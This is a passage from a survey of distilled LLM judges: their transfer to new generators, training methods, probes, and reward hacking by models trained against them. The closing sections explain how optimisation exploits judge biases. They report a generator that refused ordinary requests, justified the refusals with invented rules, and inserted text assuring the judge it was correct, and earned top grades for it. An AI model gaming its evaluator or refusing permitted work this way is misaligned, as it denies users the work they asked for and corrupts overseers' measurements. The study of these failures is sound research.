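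*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, even for large judges. In the study, 15 general models marked one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Some of this drop may be due to similarities between the two Qwen models, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, in general knowledge and verbal reasoning as well as maths. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason coherently from it to a wrong answer.

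The proof by Vossler and colleagues that a poor judge can still rank models correctly is less reassuring here, because it assumes that the judge passes the same share of every model's bad answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of Llama's bad answers and 83% of Qwen3's. If it passed 95% of good answers from both, and each model were right half the time, Llama would get a pass rate of about 64% and Qwen3 about 89%.

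Stronger generators also reduce a large judge's advantage over a small one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong maths solutions, and the gap between them narrowed as the generators improved. A developer would lose little by using the small model with a strong generator, but mainly because GPT-4o had become less useful too.

### What the answer key leaves out

The verdicts in these experiments came from an answer key, not from the teacher, so wrong labels can't explain the losses on new answers. This makes the effect of the changed input much easier to see.

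The answer key also makes retraining look easier than it would be for an ordinary distilled judge, which would need its teacher to label the new generator's answers. If the teacher misses many of the new generator's mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest it might, the labels will get worse just when the student needs retraining. The gain of up to 7.6 points is therefore probably optimistic for a judge trained on a teacher's labels.

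The retrained judges were also tested on answers from the same strong generators that supplied their training data. Their scores show how much it helps to train on a generator's answers, but not how long a retrained judge will stay accurate as newer models appear. Testing that would require a third, still stronger group of generators.

### Updating an old judge

A developer can continue training the old judge on newer answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the maths problems, giving each judge trained on weak answers one more pass of training on strong ones. This took about 1,000 updates, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

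| Base model | Test answers | Old judge | Updated judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training adapts judges to both kinds of answers in a more balanced way, and that the benefit of retraining from scratch largely disappears on strong answers. The accuracies don't support the second conclusion, since the updated judges are still 3.7 to 4.3 points less accurate than the retrained ones. The near-zero values in the paper's figure compare the updated judge with the old one, so they show that the update achieved very little for two of the three models.

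The gap between accuracy on weak and strong answers shrank for all three models, but Ministral-8B's shrank only because its accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points while its accuracy on strong answers stayed the same. This counts as an improvement under FutureProof, so a developer should look at the accuracies as well as the differences.

The update may have done so little because the judges learned more about the training questions than about the mistakes that strong generators make. On new strong answers to the training questions, the updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B each scored about three points higher than the old judges. On unseen questions, Ministral-8B gained 0.0 points and Mistral-24B gained 0.7. The strong training set reuses the questions of the weak one, so the update was a fourth pass over them. Training on new answers to new questions might work better, but the experiment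 didn't test this.

The results also depend on β in the DPO loss. The table uses β = 1. With β = 0.1, which allows larger changes to the model, Llama improved a little more on strong answers, but Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B became worse than the old judges on both kinds of answers.

### Unseen questions

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of new questions by keeping the generators fixed and comparing the judges on new answers to training questions and to unseen questions from the same collection. On maths, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on the unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with both losses. The exception, Ministral-8B fine-tuned on strong answers, gained 0.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, all 12 judges dropped by between 1.1 and 4.5 points.

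The unseen maths questions were not noticeably harder. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by only 0.3 points on average, so nearly all of the loss must come from training. The judges had probably memorised something about the training problems, perhaps their answers. A judge that has memorised a problem's answer can compare it with the last line of each solution without evaluating the reasoning. Memorisation would also fit the large losses of Mistral-24B, which has more capacity to memorise.

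If so, the effect may be smaller for essays and advice, which have no single correct answer to remember. The scores of judges such as PandaLM and JudgeLM already reflect this loss, because their ordinary tests use new questions. The main lesson is that a judge should not be tested on questions from its training data. But a developer who runs the same benchmark every month could benefit from the effect, because training the judge on the benchmark's questions should make it more accurate there.

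Unseen questions from the same collection have the same subject, style and general difficulty as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a judge trained on olympiad problems would assess, say, statistics homework.

### Evidence without an answer key

The findings also hold beyond maths on MMLU-Pro, but the effects are smaller. Judges trained on weak models' answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. But every MMLU-Pro question has one correct option. There is less evidence on open-ended answers, and much of it comes from reward models.

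In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the scores of ordinary reward models with those implied by a DPO-trained language model, which depend on how much more likely training has made each answer. They tested changes in questions and answers separately. To change the questions, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change only the answers, they trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences labelled by GPT-4, and tested on new answers from Llama 3 8B to questions from the same collection, also labelled by GPT-4.

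The two methods were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source, where the ordinary reward model won in 52% of experiments. It won in over 90% on data from other sources, and also did better in both controlled tests. Testing only on data from the training source would have missed this difference. However, Lin and colleagues did not retrain either kind of model on the new answers, so their results, unlike the shelf-life study's, can't show whether the models failed to transfer or the new pairs were harder.

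Retraining seems to help outside maths. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studied summarisation and chat, using a reward model that learned from one version of a writing model and then scored that model's answers as they changed during training. It reports significantly better final writing models when the reward model was retrained at intervals, with its old examples reweighted to match the current answers. This evidence is indirect because it measures the quality of the final writing model, not the reward model's accuracy.

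A new generator can also make a judge less accurate without being a stronger model. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of judges that check answers for safety, found that a change such as a different writing style could raise a judge's error rate by up to 0.24. A new model may have both an unfamiliar style and subtler mistakes, and a test that only compares weak and strong generators can't separate their effects.

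In at least one recent case, a judge-based reward transferred successfully to answers from a new model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward whose probabilities were calibrated, or adjusted to match how often answers are correct, on answers from four models. It then scored 25,600 answers from a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, while that model was still being trained. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The case involves one small generator and questions with an answer key, and the new answers may have been no harder to judge than the old ones. Still, it shows that a new generator doesn't always make a judge unreliable, so a developer should measure how much less reliable the judge has become before retraining it.

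## Training choices meant to widen transfer

The judges that transferred worst were trained on narrow data. PandaLM's training data had one format, five generators and one teacher, and Prometheus's had only single answers with a rubric. Developers of newer judges argue that this narrowness, rather than fine-tuning itself, turned the models into task-specific classifiers, and that broader data would fix the problem. If they are right, a judge trained on varied data should beat the model it started from, even on data absent from its training. The starting model is the right comparison because general models have improved so fast that a new judge can beat an old one without gaining anything from judge training.

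### Several formats in one judge

The simplest way to widen transfer is to train a judge on many judging tasks at once. FLAMe, a family of judges that Google released in 2024, learned from about five million human judgments on more than 100 tasks. Its labels came from people, so it isn't strictly a distilled judge. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) credits FLAMe and similar judges with generalising to new tasks, prompts and criteria.

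*Prometheus 2* (2024) combined two formats in another way. Its developers fine-tuned one copy of a model to grade single answers and another copy to compare pairs, then merged the two by averaging their weights:

θ = αθ_g + (1 − α)θ_p,

where θ_g and θ_p are the weights of the grading copy and the pairwise copy, and α sets the balance. Both copies start from the same weights θ₀, so with α at one half the merged model is θ₀ plus half of each copy's changes. If a weight starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.56 in one copy and 0.48 in the other, the merged value is 0.52. Changes that both copies made survive in full, changes that only one made shrink by half, and opposite changes cancel. The developers found that the merged judge did better than a model trained on both formats together, which suggests that the formats can interfere with each other during joint training. But merging can't teach a format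 that neither copy has seen.

Xu and colleagues returned to joint training on a larger scale. They trained their FARE judges on 2.5 million samples of five tasks: comparing two answers, grading one answer, checking an answer with a reference, checking it without one, and finding the faulty step in a solution. About 1.4 million samples came from existing collections labelled by people and strong models. The team made the rest by inserting errors, such as an extra argument, into correct function calls (commands a model uses to operate other software), and by sampling answers from 12 generators and marking them against an answer key. The variety of generators addresses a weakness measured by Singh and colleagues, who found that retraining on newer answers helped in every setting they tested.

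Most such data has a verdict but no explanation to learn from. FARE's training fills the gap by rejection sampling, repeated on one batch of data after another:

1. The current judge writes four judgments of each case.
2. The developers keep one judgment, chosen at random, that reached the labelled verdict, and drop the case if none did.
3. They fine-tune the judge on the judgments they kept, and the updated judge writes the next batch.

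The judge learns from explanations it wrote itself, which avoids the mismatch that comes from copying another model's. But a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. A judge that guesses at random on a pair will reach the labelled verdict at least once in four tries 94% of the time. If the label is wrong, rejection sampling selects arguments for the wrong answer, so it doesn't remove a teacher's systematic errors.

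### How much the wider training adds

FARE-20B starts from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. FARE-8B starts from a version of Qwen3-8B that Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned on outputs from a larger Qwen model, because they considered the released version over-trained. The table compares both judges with their starting models and with the released Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses shown in both orders.

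| Test | Qwen3-8B, released | FARE-8B's start | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (right and wrong answers) | 52.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 43.6 | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.8 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench (resistance to style) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (use of tools) | 64.8 | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
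| ProcessBench (faulty steps) | 56.7 | 38.3 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (with reference) | 70.9 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Both judges beat their starting models on all seven tests, so fine-tuning on varied data doesn't have to narrow a model. But the gains vary widely. They are largest for tool use and faulty steps, which both had many examples in the training set, and small on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, where the released Qwen3-8B is slightly better than FARE-8B. The results support adding a task to the training data if the judge will be used for it. They give less evidence about tasks that the training data leaves out, because every test in the table uses a format that FARE was trained on.

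A test on code comes closer to measuring transfer to a new criterion. In it, judges compared the quality of test cases for programs. Broad training put FARE-20B 11.7 points above gpt-oss-20B before any extra training on code. Training on another 15,000 pairs of programming answers, a fairly small amount of data, added 10.5 points.

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained by a method closer to classic distillation. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote judgments, and the developers kept those whose verdicts matched a human label or an answer key. For judgments about style, which have no answer key, they used the teacher's choice. The students were smaller Qwen2.5 models.

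| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | CompassJudger-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | CompassJudger-2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 23.2 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| RewardBench | 79.7 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| RMB (helpfulness and safety) | 69.0 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| JudgerBenchV2 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

The 7B student improved on every test, but the 32B student got worse on two of the four. Judge training seems to help less when the starting model is already strong. The starting model scored 23.2% on JudgeBench, close to the 25% expected from guessing separately in each answer order, so its score probably reflects verdicts that changed with the order. If so, some of the 40-point gain came from greater consistency rather than better recognition of correct answers.

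Overlap between training and test questions may also have raised CompassJudger-2's score on JudgeBench. Singh and colleagues found that judges are more accurate on questions they have trained on. CompassJudger-2 trained on answers to MMLU, and JudgeBench takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro, which reuses many of MMLU's. The CompassJudger-2 paper describes no step for removing shared questions.

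CompassJudger-2 shows that a model can be trained as a judge without losing its general abilities. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, CompassJudger-2-7B scored 74.5%, close to the 73.2% of its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. RISE-Judge, another judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction data into CompassJudger-2's training set and found that this data mostly preserved general ability. Removing it hardly changed how well the model judged, so the loss of general ability wasn't what limited the judge on these tests.

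### Reasoning, base model or checked labels?

J1 and JudgeLRM, two families of judges from 2025, use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason before its verdict. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version of the method, the training signal for judgment i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r).

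If three of four judgments are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets a value of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the right judgments more likely and the wrong one less likely. A pair gives no training signal when all four judgments agree. This method doesn't need a teacher to write the reasoning, but if a teacher supplies the labels, the judge can still learn the teacher's systematic errors.

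The JudgeBench scores that Xu and colleagues list show why it is hard to credit reinforcement learning with a judge's success.

| Model | Judge training | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner-8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 30.2% |
| J1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| RM-R1-14B | Reinforcement learning | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.3% |
| FARE-8B | Rejection sampling | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | None | 59.4% |
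| J1-70B | Reinforcement learning | 60.0% |
| FARE-20B | Rejection sampling | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | None | 84.9% |

EvalPlanner-8B and J1-8B both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and J1-8B scores 11.8 points higher. At 70 billion parameters, J1's lead is only 3.4 points. These results favour J1's reinforcement learning, although the recipes may differ in other ways. The base model makes about as much difference, since Qwen3-8B beats J1-8B by 10.3 points with no judge training. Three quarters of the 13.7-point lead over J1-8B that Xu and colleagues emphasise for FARE-8B is therefore already present in the released Qwen3-8B. FARE-8B leads Qwen3-8B by 12 pairs out of 350, which could be sampling error.

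Experiments with untrained judges isolate the effect of reasoning better, because the model stays the same. Laddha and colleagues had 13 small models judge answers either in ten tokens or after reasoning at length. On maths, eight of the 13 were more accurate with the short verdict. These judges had a reference solution, so they often only had to compare two final answers. On general reasoning, eight were more accurate after reasoning at length. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Reasoning therefore helps when the judge has something to work out, but can lower accuracy when a quick comparison is enough.

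Training a judge to reason before it answers had mixed effects on how well it scored open-ended answers. Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of Phi-4 trained this way. Its scores for MT-Bench conversations had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models, against 0.21 for Phi-4. But on summaries graded by people, Phi-4 did slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.48. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from the judge growing more similar to other large models. Taking a majority vote over 32 judgments, which also uses more computation for each verdict, raised FARE-20B's score on one set of knowledge questions by 3.3 points but lowered its score on programming answers by 2.0.

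Checked labels are harder to separate from the other causes. FARE and CompassJudger-2 both mix labels from answer keys with labels from people and models, so their scores don't show how much the answer keys contributed. Zhang and colleagues did test a loss that gives extra weight to the verdict token:

max(0, γ − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict)).

With γ at 10, the loss penalizes the student until the right verdict is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. Adding this loss raised the 7B student's average over four tests from 69.9 to 72.1, but most of that gain came from RMB. On JudgeBench, the student judged only eight more of the 620 pairs correctly. Using a DPO-style loss instead slightly lowered the average. Most of the student's improvement was already present before this loss was added.

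To measure how much an answer key helps, a developer would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs, one with the key's labels and one with a teacher's, and test both on new kinds of questions.

### Programs that stand in for the teacher

*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes PAJAMA, a system in which a strong model writes short programs that score answers, and these programs label the pairs instead of the model itself. The strong model is needed only once, however many pairs there are.

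Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 Python programs for each dataset. Each request included ten labelled examples and one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or logical structure. Each program takes a question and one answer and returns a number. A program for relevance might count how many of the question's words recur in the answer, and one for structure might look for paragraphs and linking words. The system drops near copies of earlier programs, then rescales the remaining programs' scores to run from 0 to 1.

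For each pair of answers, a program votes based on d, its score for the first answer minus its score for the second. It votes for the first answer if d > τ, for the second if d < −τ, and otherwise abstains. If τ is 0.05, a program that scores the answers 0.72 and 0.51 votes for the first, and one that scores them 0.80 and 0.83 abstains. The developers set τ for each program using up to 500 labelled pairs and keep the most accurate programs, between 8 and 21 per dataset. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, and weights the votes accordingly.

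The programs matched 78.1% of the labels on five datasets, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B and 7.6 points below GPT-5. They made about 440 judgments a second on an ordinary processor. The programs are mediocre judges, but their labels were useful for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B as a reward model on 20,000 pairs, once with labels from GPT-4 and once with labels from the programs, and repeated this with pairs from another source.

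| | Prometheus pairs, GPT-4's labels | Prometheus pairs, programs' labels | JudgeLM pairs, GPT-4's labels | JudgeLM pairs, programs' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same source | 97.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 | 82.8 |
| RewardBench: Chat | 68.4 | 79.3 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 38.8 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 55.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 46.0 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
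| RewardBench average | 52.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 61.6 |
| Cost of labels | $364 | $7 | $296 | $6 |

The models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher on held-out pairs, where GPT-4 also supplied the ground truth. On RewardBench, the models trained on the programs' labels scored 3.60 and 4.05 points higher. A developer who chose between the models using only the held-out pairs would have picked the one with the lower RewardBench score both times.

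Several features of the programs could explain this. They apply the same few measurements to every question, so their labels can't reflect GPT-4's preferences on particular subjects. They score each answer separately, which rules out position bias. Their mistakes may also be fairly random, since the reward model trained on their labels evidently averaged some of them out. It agreed with GPT-4 on 92.2% of Prometheus pairs and 82.8% of JudgeLM pairs, compared with 88.8% and 81.1% for the programs themselves.

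The experiment doesn't test a simpler explanation, that Claude Opus 4.6 is much newer than GPT-4. Programs written by GPT-4o matched 82.2% of Prometheus labels and 72.8% of JudgeLM labels, 6.6 and 8.3 points less than Claude's programs. Huang and colleagues didn't train reward models on the labels from GPT-4o's programs. A fairer test would have one model write both the programs and the direct labels. The programs also depend on GPT-4, because its verdicts supplied the examples and the labels used to select and adjust them.

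All four reward models are weak in absolute terms. Guessing scores 50, and GPT-3.5 averaged 64.5 as a judge on the same benchmark. Nearly half of the 4.05-point gain comes from one set of maths pairs, on which accuracy rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. In those pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the incorrect ones, so a reward model could score this high by rewarding the human style without checking the maths. On programming answers, both models trained on JudgeLM pairs stayed below 50%.

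Training on programs' labels can also give a student the wrong shortcut. On LLMBar's Neighbor subset, where the wrong answer is a polished reply to a similar question, the reward model trained on programs' labels for Prometheus pairs scored 14.9%, compared with 39.6% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels. With JudgeLM pairs, the programs' labels did better, at 44.8% against 35.1%. An earlier experiment with program-written labels, in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, found gains on trick questions from both sources, so the benefit on such questions isn't reliable. Programs also can't check whether a date is correct. The criterion for factual accuracy rewards names, dates and numbers, which a confident error also contains.

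A program's rules can be inspected, unlike a model's weights. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent look for biases in the programs and edit them, for example by removing bonus points for lists. After the edits, adding decorative formatting changed the verdict on 13.7% of pairs, down from 23.1%. But the formatted answer's share of wins rose from 48.9% to 53.3%, so the verdicts became steadier but not less biased. The programs transferred fairly well between datasets. Using programs written for another dataset lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, after the developers had refitted the thresholds and selection to the new dataset.

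### Reading a judge's activations

Another option is to leave the judge's weights alone and train a small classifier on what happens inside it. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this in September 2026 with 50 open models. As a model reads a pair, each of its layers produces a set of numbers, called activations. From these they computed how strongly each layer leaned towards the first answer, averaged over both orders, and fitted

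P(first better) = σ(b + Σ wₗsₗ),

where sₗ is the leaning of layer l, and the weights wₗ and b come from human labels. A classifier of this kind is called a probe. For a judge with 40 layers it has only 41 parameters to learn.

On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the judges' verdicts matched people's labels 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders. The probe reached 75.8%, and a larger one that used the activations more directly reached 84.6%. Some of that accuracy is an artifact of the test, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the larger probe still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% with shuffled labels. The models' activations therefore contained information about the better answer that their verdicts didn't reflect.

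They also compared the probe with full fine-tuning of Mistral-Small-24B, giving both the same 3,349 human labels.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 225 | 78.7% | 81.8% | 89.3% |
| JudgeBench | 93 | 54.8% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 225 | 71.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| All, including 47 LLMBar pairs | 590 | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |

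After fine-tuning, the judge got 128 of the 225 safety pairs right, down from 161, although the training pool included safety pairs from the same collection. A developer who checked only RewardBench 2 would have seen an improvement and missed this decline. The result comes from one standard recipe that nobody had tuned, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning always harms safety judgments.

A second experiment in the paper instead favors LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In tests on four judges with 256 labels, LoRA raised accuracy on the safety pairs from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. Averaged over three tests, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 72.4% with LoRA and to 63.4% with the probe. However, the probe takes almost no compute to train and can't damage the judge, since a developer can always return to the original verdicts.

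A probe doesn't solve the transfer problem, because it needs labels from the kind of data it will judge, much as a fine-tuned student does. A probe fitted on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lost 29 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, when fitted on other benchmarks and applied without adjustment, beat the judge's own verdicts on only one benchmark of eight. A version that pooled several datasets did better, but gained just three points.

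### Small models without judge training

A developer might also use a current small model as it is. Laddha and colleagues found this works well for marking answers against a reference solution. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, judged 88.2% of answers correctly, 1.3 percentage points behind the best 14-billion-parameter model. Easy questions inflate these figures. The two models that generated the answers solved an average of 89% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the eight question sets, so a judge that marked every answer correct would have scored 89% there.

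Models that haven't been trained as judges don't always transfer well either. When limited to ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B judged 95.9% of maths answers correctly, but 58.7% of answers to general reasoning questions. Phi-4's drop was about ten points. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 models at marking answers right or wrong, but came ninth at scoring MT-Bench conversations. General training, like fine-tuning on preference labels, can evidently produce a narrow judge.

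Untuned models respond to new instructions, which the student judges of 2023 hardly did, but not always in useful ways. A prompt telling the judge to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers that showed some effort. The same prompt changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 0.1 points. The study included no distilled judges, so it doesn't test whether judge training would have improved these models. It does give developers a baseline that needs no judge training, and the FARE results suggest that a new student judge will sometimes fail to beat it.

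### Scores on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2

Small judges still have a lot of room to improve on JudgeBench. In October 2025, the best small judge in Xu and colleagues' comparison, FARE-20B, judged 64.3% of pairs correctly in both orders, about 20 points behind GPT-5. The 50 open models that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested in 2026 averaged 51.6% accuracy when each pair counted once, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the verdicts over both orders raised this to 54.5%. Many of those models are old or very small, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform. The most accurate was Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with no judge training.

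Scores from different papers are hard to compare. RISE-Judge-32B scored 46.9% on JudgeBench in Xu and colleagues' table and 63.9% in Zhang and colleagues'. The percentages in the first table fit a set of 350 pairs, and most of the percentages in the second fit a set of 620, so the teams seem to have used different parts of the benchmark. They may also have used different prompts or scoring rules. CompassJudger-2-7B's score of 63.1% therefore doesn't show that it is better than FARE-8B, which scored 55.7%.

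On RewardBench 2, the same 50 models averaged 62.0%, or 68.4% over both orders, and the best was Skywork-Critic-8B, a model trained as a judge. These figures aren't comparable with the benchmark's public leaderboard, because Mukherjee and Sitaram used pairs and the benchmark normally asks for the best of four answers. Length is also a serious problem in their version, since a classifier trained only on the lengths of the two answers predicted the right one 96% of the time. A student trained on similar pairs could score highly by learning that pattern, even if none of the test questions appeared in its training data.

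## What happens when a model is trained against a distilled judge

JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 test every judge on the same fixed set of answers, so an error on one answer in a thousand hardly affects the judge's benchmark score. The same error can ruin a generator trained against the judge, because training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the judge overrates.

### How selection makes rare errors common

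The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n selection, in which the generator writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge scores these answers perfectly. Suppose also that one answer in a thousand has a flaw that lowers its true quality to −3, but the judge scores it above every ordinary answer. This judge picks the better answer in 99.8% of random pairs.

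The judge picks a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n answers has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.70 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

The judge's score for the chosen answer rises with each row of the table, while true quality rises and then falls sharply. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the generator itself. If about 1 in 1,000 answers were flawed at the start and each round of training doubled the odds of a flawed answer, about half of the output would be flawed after ten rounds.

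*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is true quality, B is the judge's bias and ε is random noise. Reward hacking is training that raises the average of B. Noise largely averages out over training, as a teacher's random errors do, but a bias rewards the same kind of answer every time.

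A bias can only be rewarded if the generator produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems against seven judges, after planting 14 kinds of worthless answer in its earlier training data. They predicted that the model would first exploit the kind with the highest exposure,

exposure = N × p × f,

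where N is the number of answers per training step (256 here), p is the share of answers of that kind, and f is how often the judge accepts them. This was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation took hold. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

In these runs, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. On hard problems, the model exploited one fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model that judge was trained from in only one. The worthless answers were so rare, at 19 in about 175,000 of the original model's answers, that they had to be planted. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a generator finds first, but not how often generators find one unaided.

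The judge rewarded a flaw between 234 and 804 times before it dominated the model's answers. If a flaw starts in one answer in a thousand and stays at that rate, it would take about 900 steps to be rewarded 234 times, so a short trial run could easily miss it.

More labels from the teacher improve a distilled judge, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used the students to choose among up to 8,192 answers and measured the largest gain in the teacher's score, which they treated as the true reward, at any level of selection. In their theory, this gain is roughly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of labels, so going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise it by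 only about 40%. The experiments fit that curve well. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest student, but both curves flatten quickly.

### Distilled judges as the source of reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most direct test of distilled judges in this role. They borrowed the design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a "gold" model stands in for people. It labels the training data for smaller judges and later scores the generators trained against them. The experiment, published in March, had four steps:

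1. The teacher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models as students. Non-reasoning students, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the grade. Reasoning students, with up to 8 billion, learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and then the grade. A round of reinforcement learning followed, which mostly fixed badly formatted output.
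3. They trained three generators, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against the students by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps, with eight answers to each instruction.
4. At intervals during training, the student and the teacher both graded the generator's answers to 1,000 new instructions.

Most generators trained against a non-reasoning student eventually earned the maximum grade of 9 from it, while the teacher's grades for them rose for a while and then fell. With larger students, the teacher's grades peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14B student.

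With the 4B and 8B reasoning students, the teacher's grades kept rising along with the student's. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The 1.7B reasoning student did less well, and the teacher's grades eventually fell.)

The students' agreement with the teacher on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, would not have predicted these results.

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's grades late in training |
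|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by the teacher | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the teacher | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the teacher's grades alone | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the teacher's grades alone | 0.860 | Fell |

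Training against the student with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against a student less than a third of its size, with lower agreement, did not appear to. The students in the last two rows wrote out their reasoning, but generators trained against them still hacked the reward. Those students had learned to reason by reinforcement learning on the teacher's grades, without seeing the teacher's own reasoning.

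### What was behind the 89.6%

The Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B reasoning student also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. There, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers to 250 prompts with answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8B model scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 36.4%.

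When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had stopped doing what users asked. In the more than 100 examples they inspected, it consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and added text assuring the judge that the response was correct. One user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. The model declined to write it, and the teacher gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

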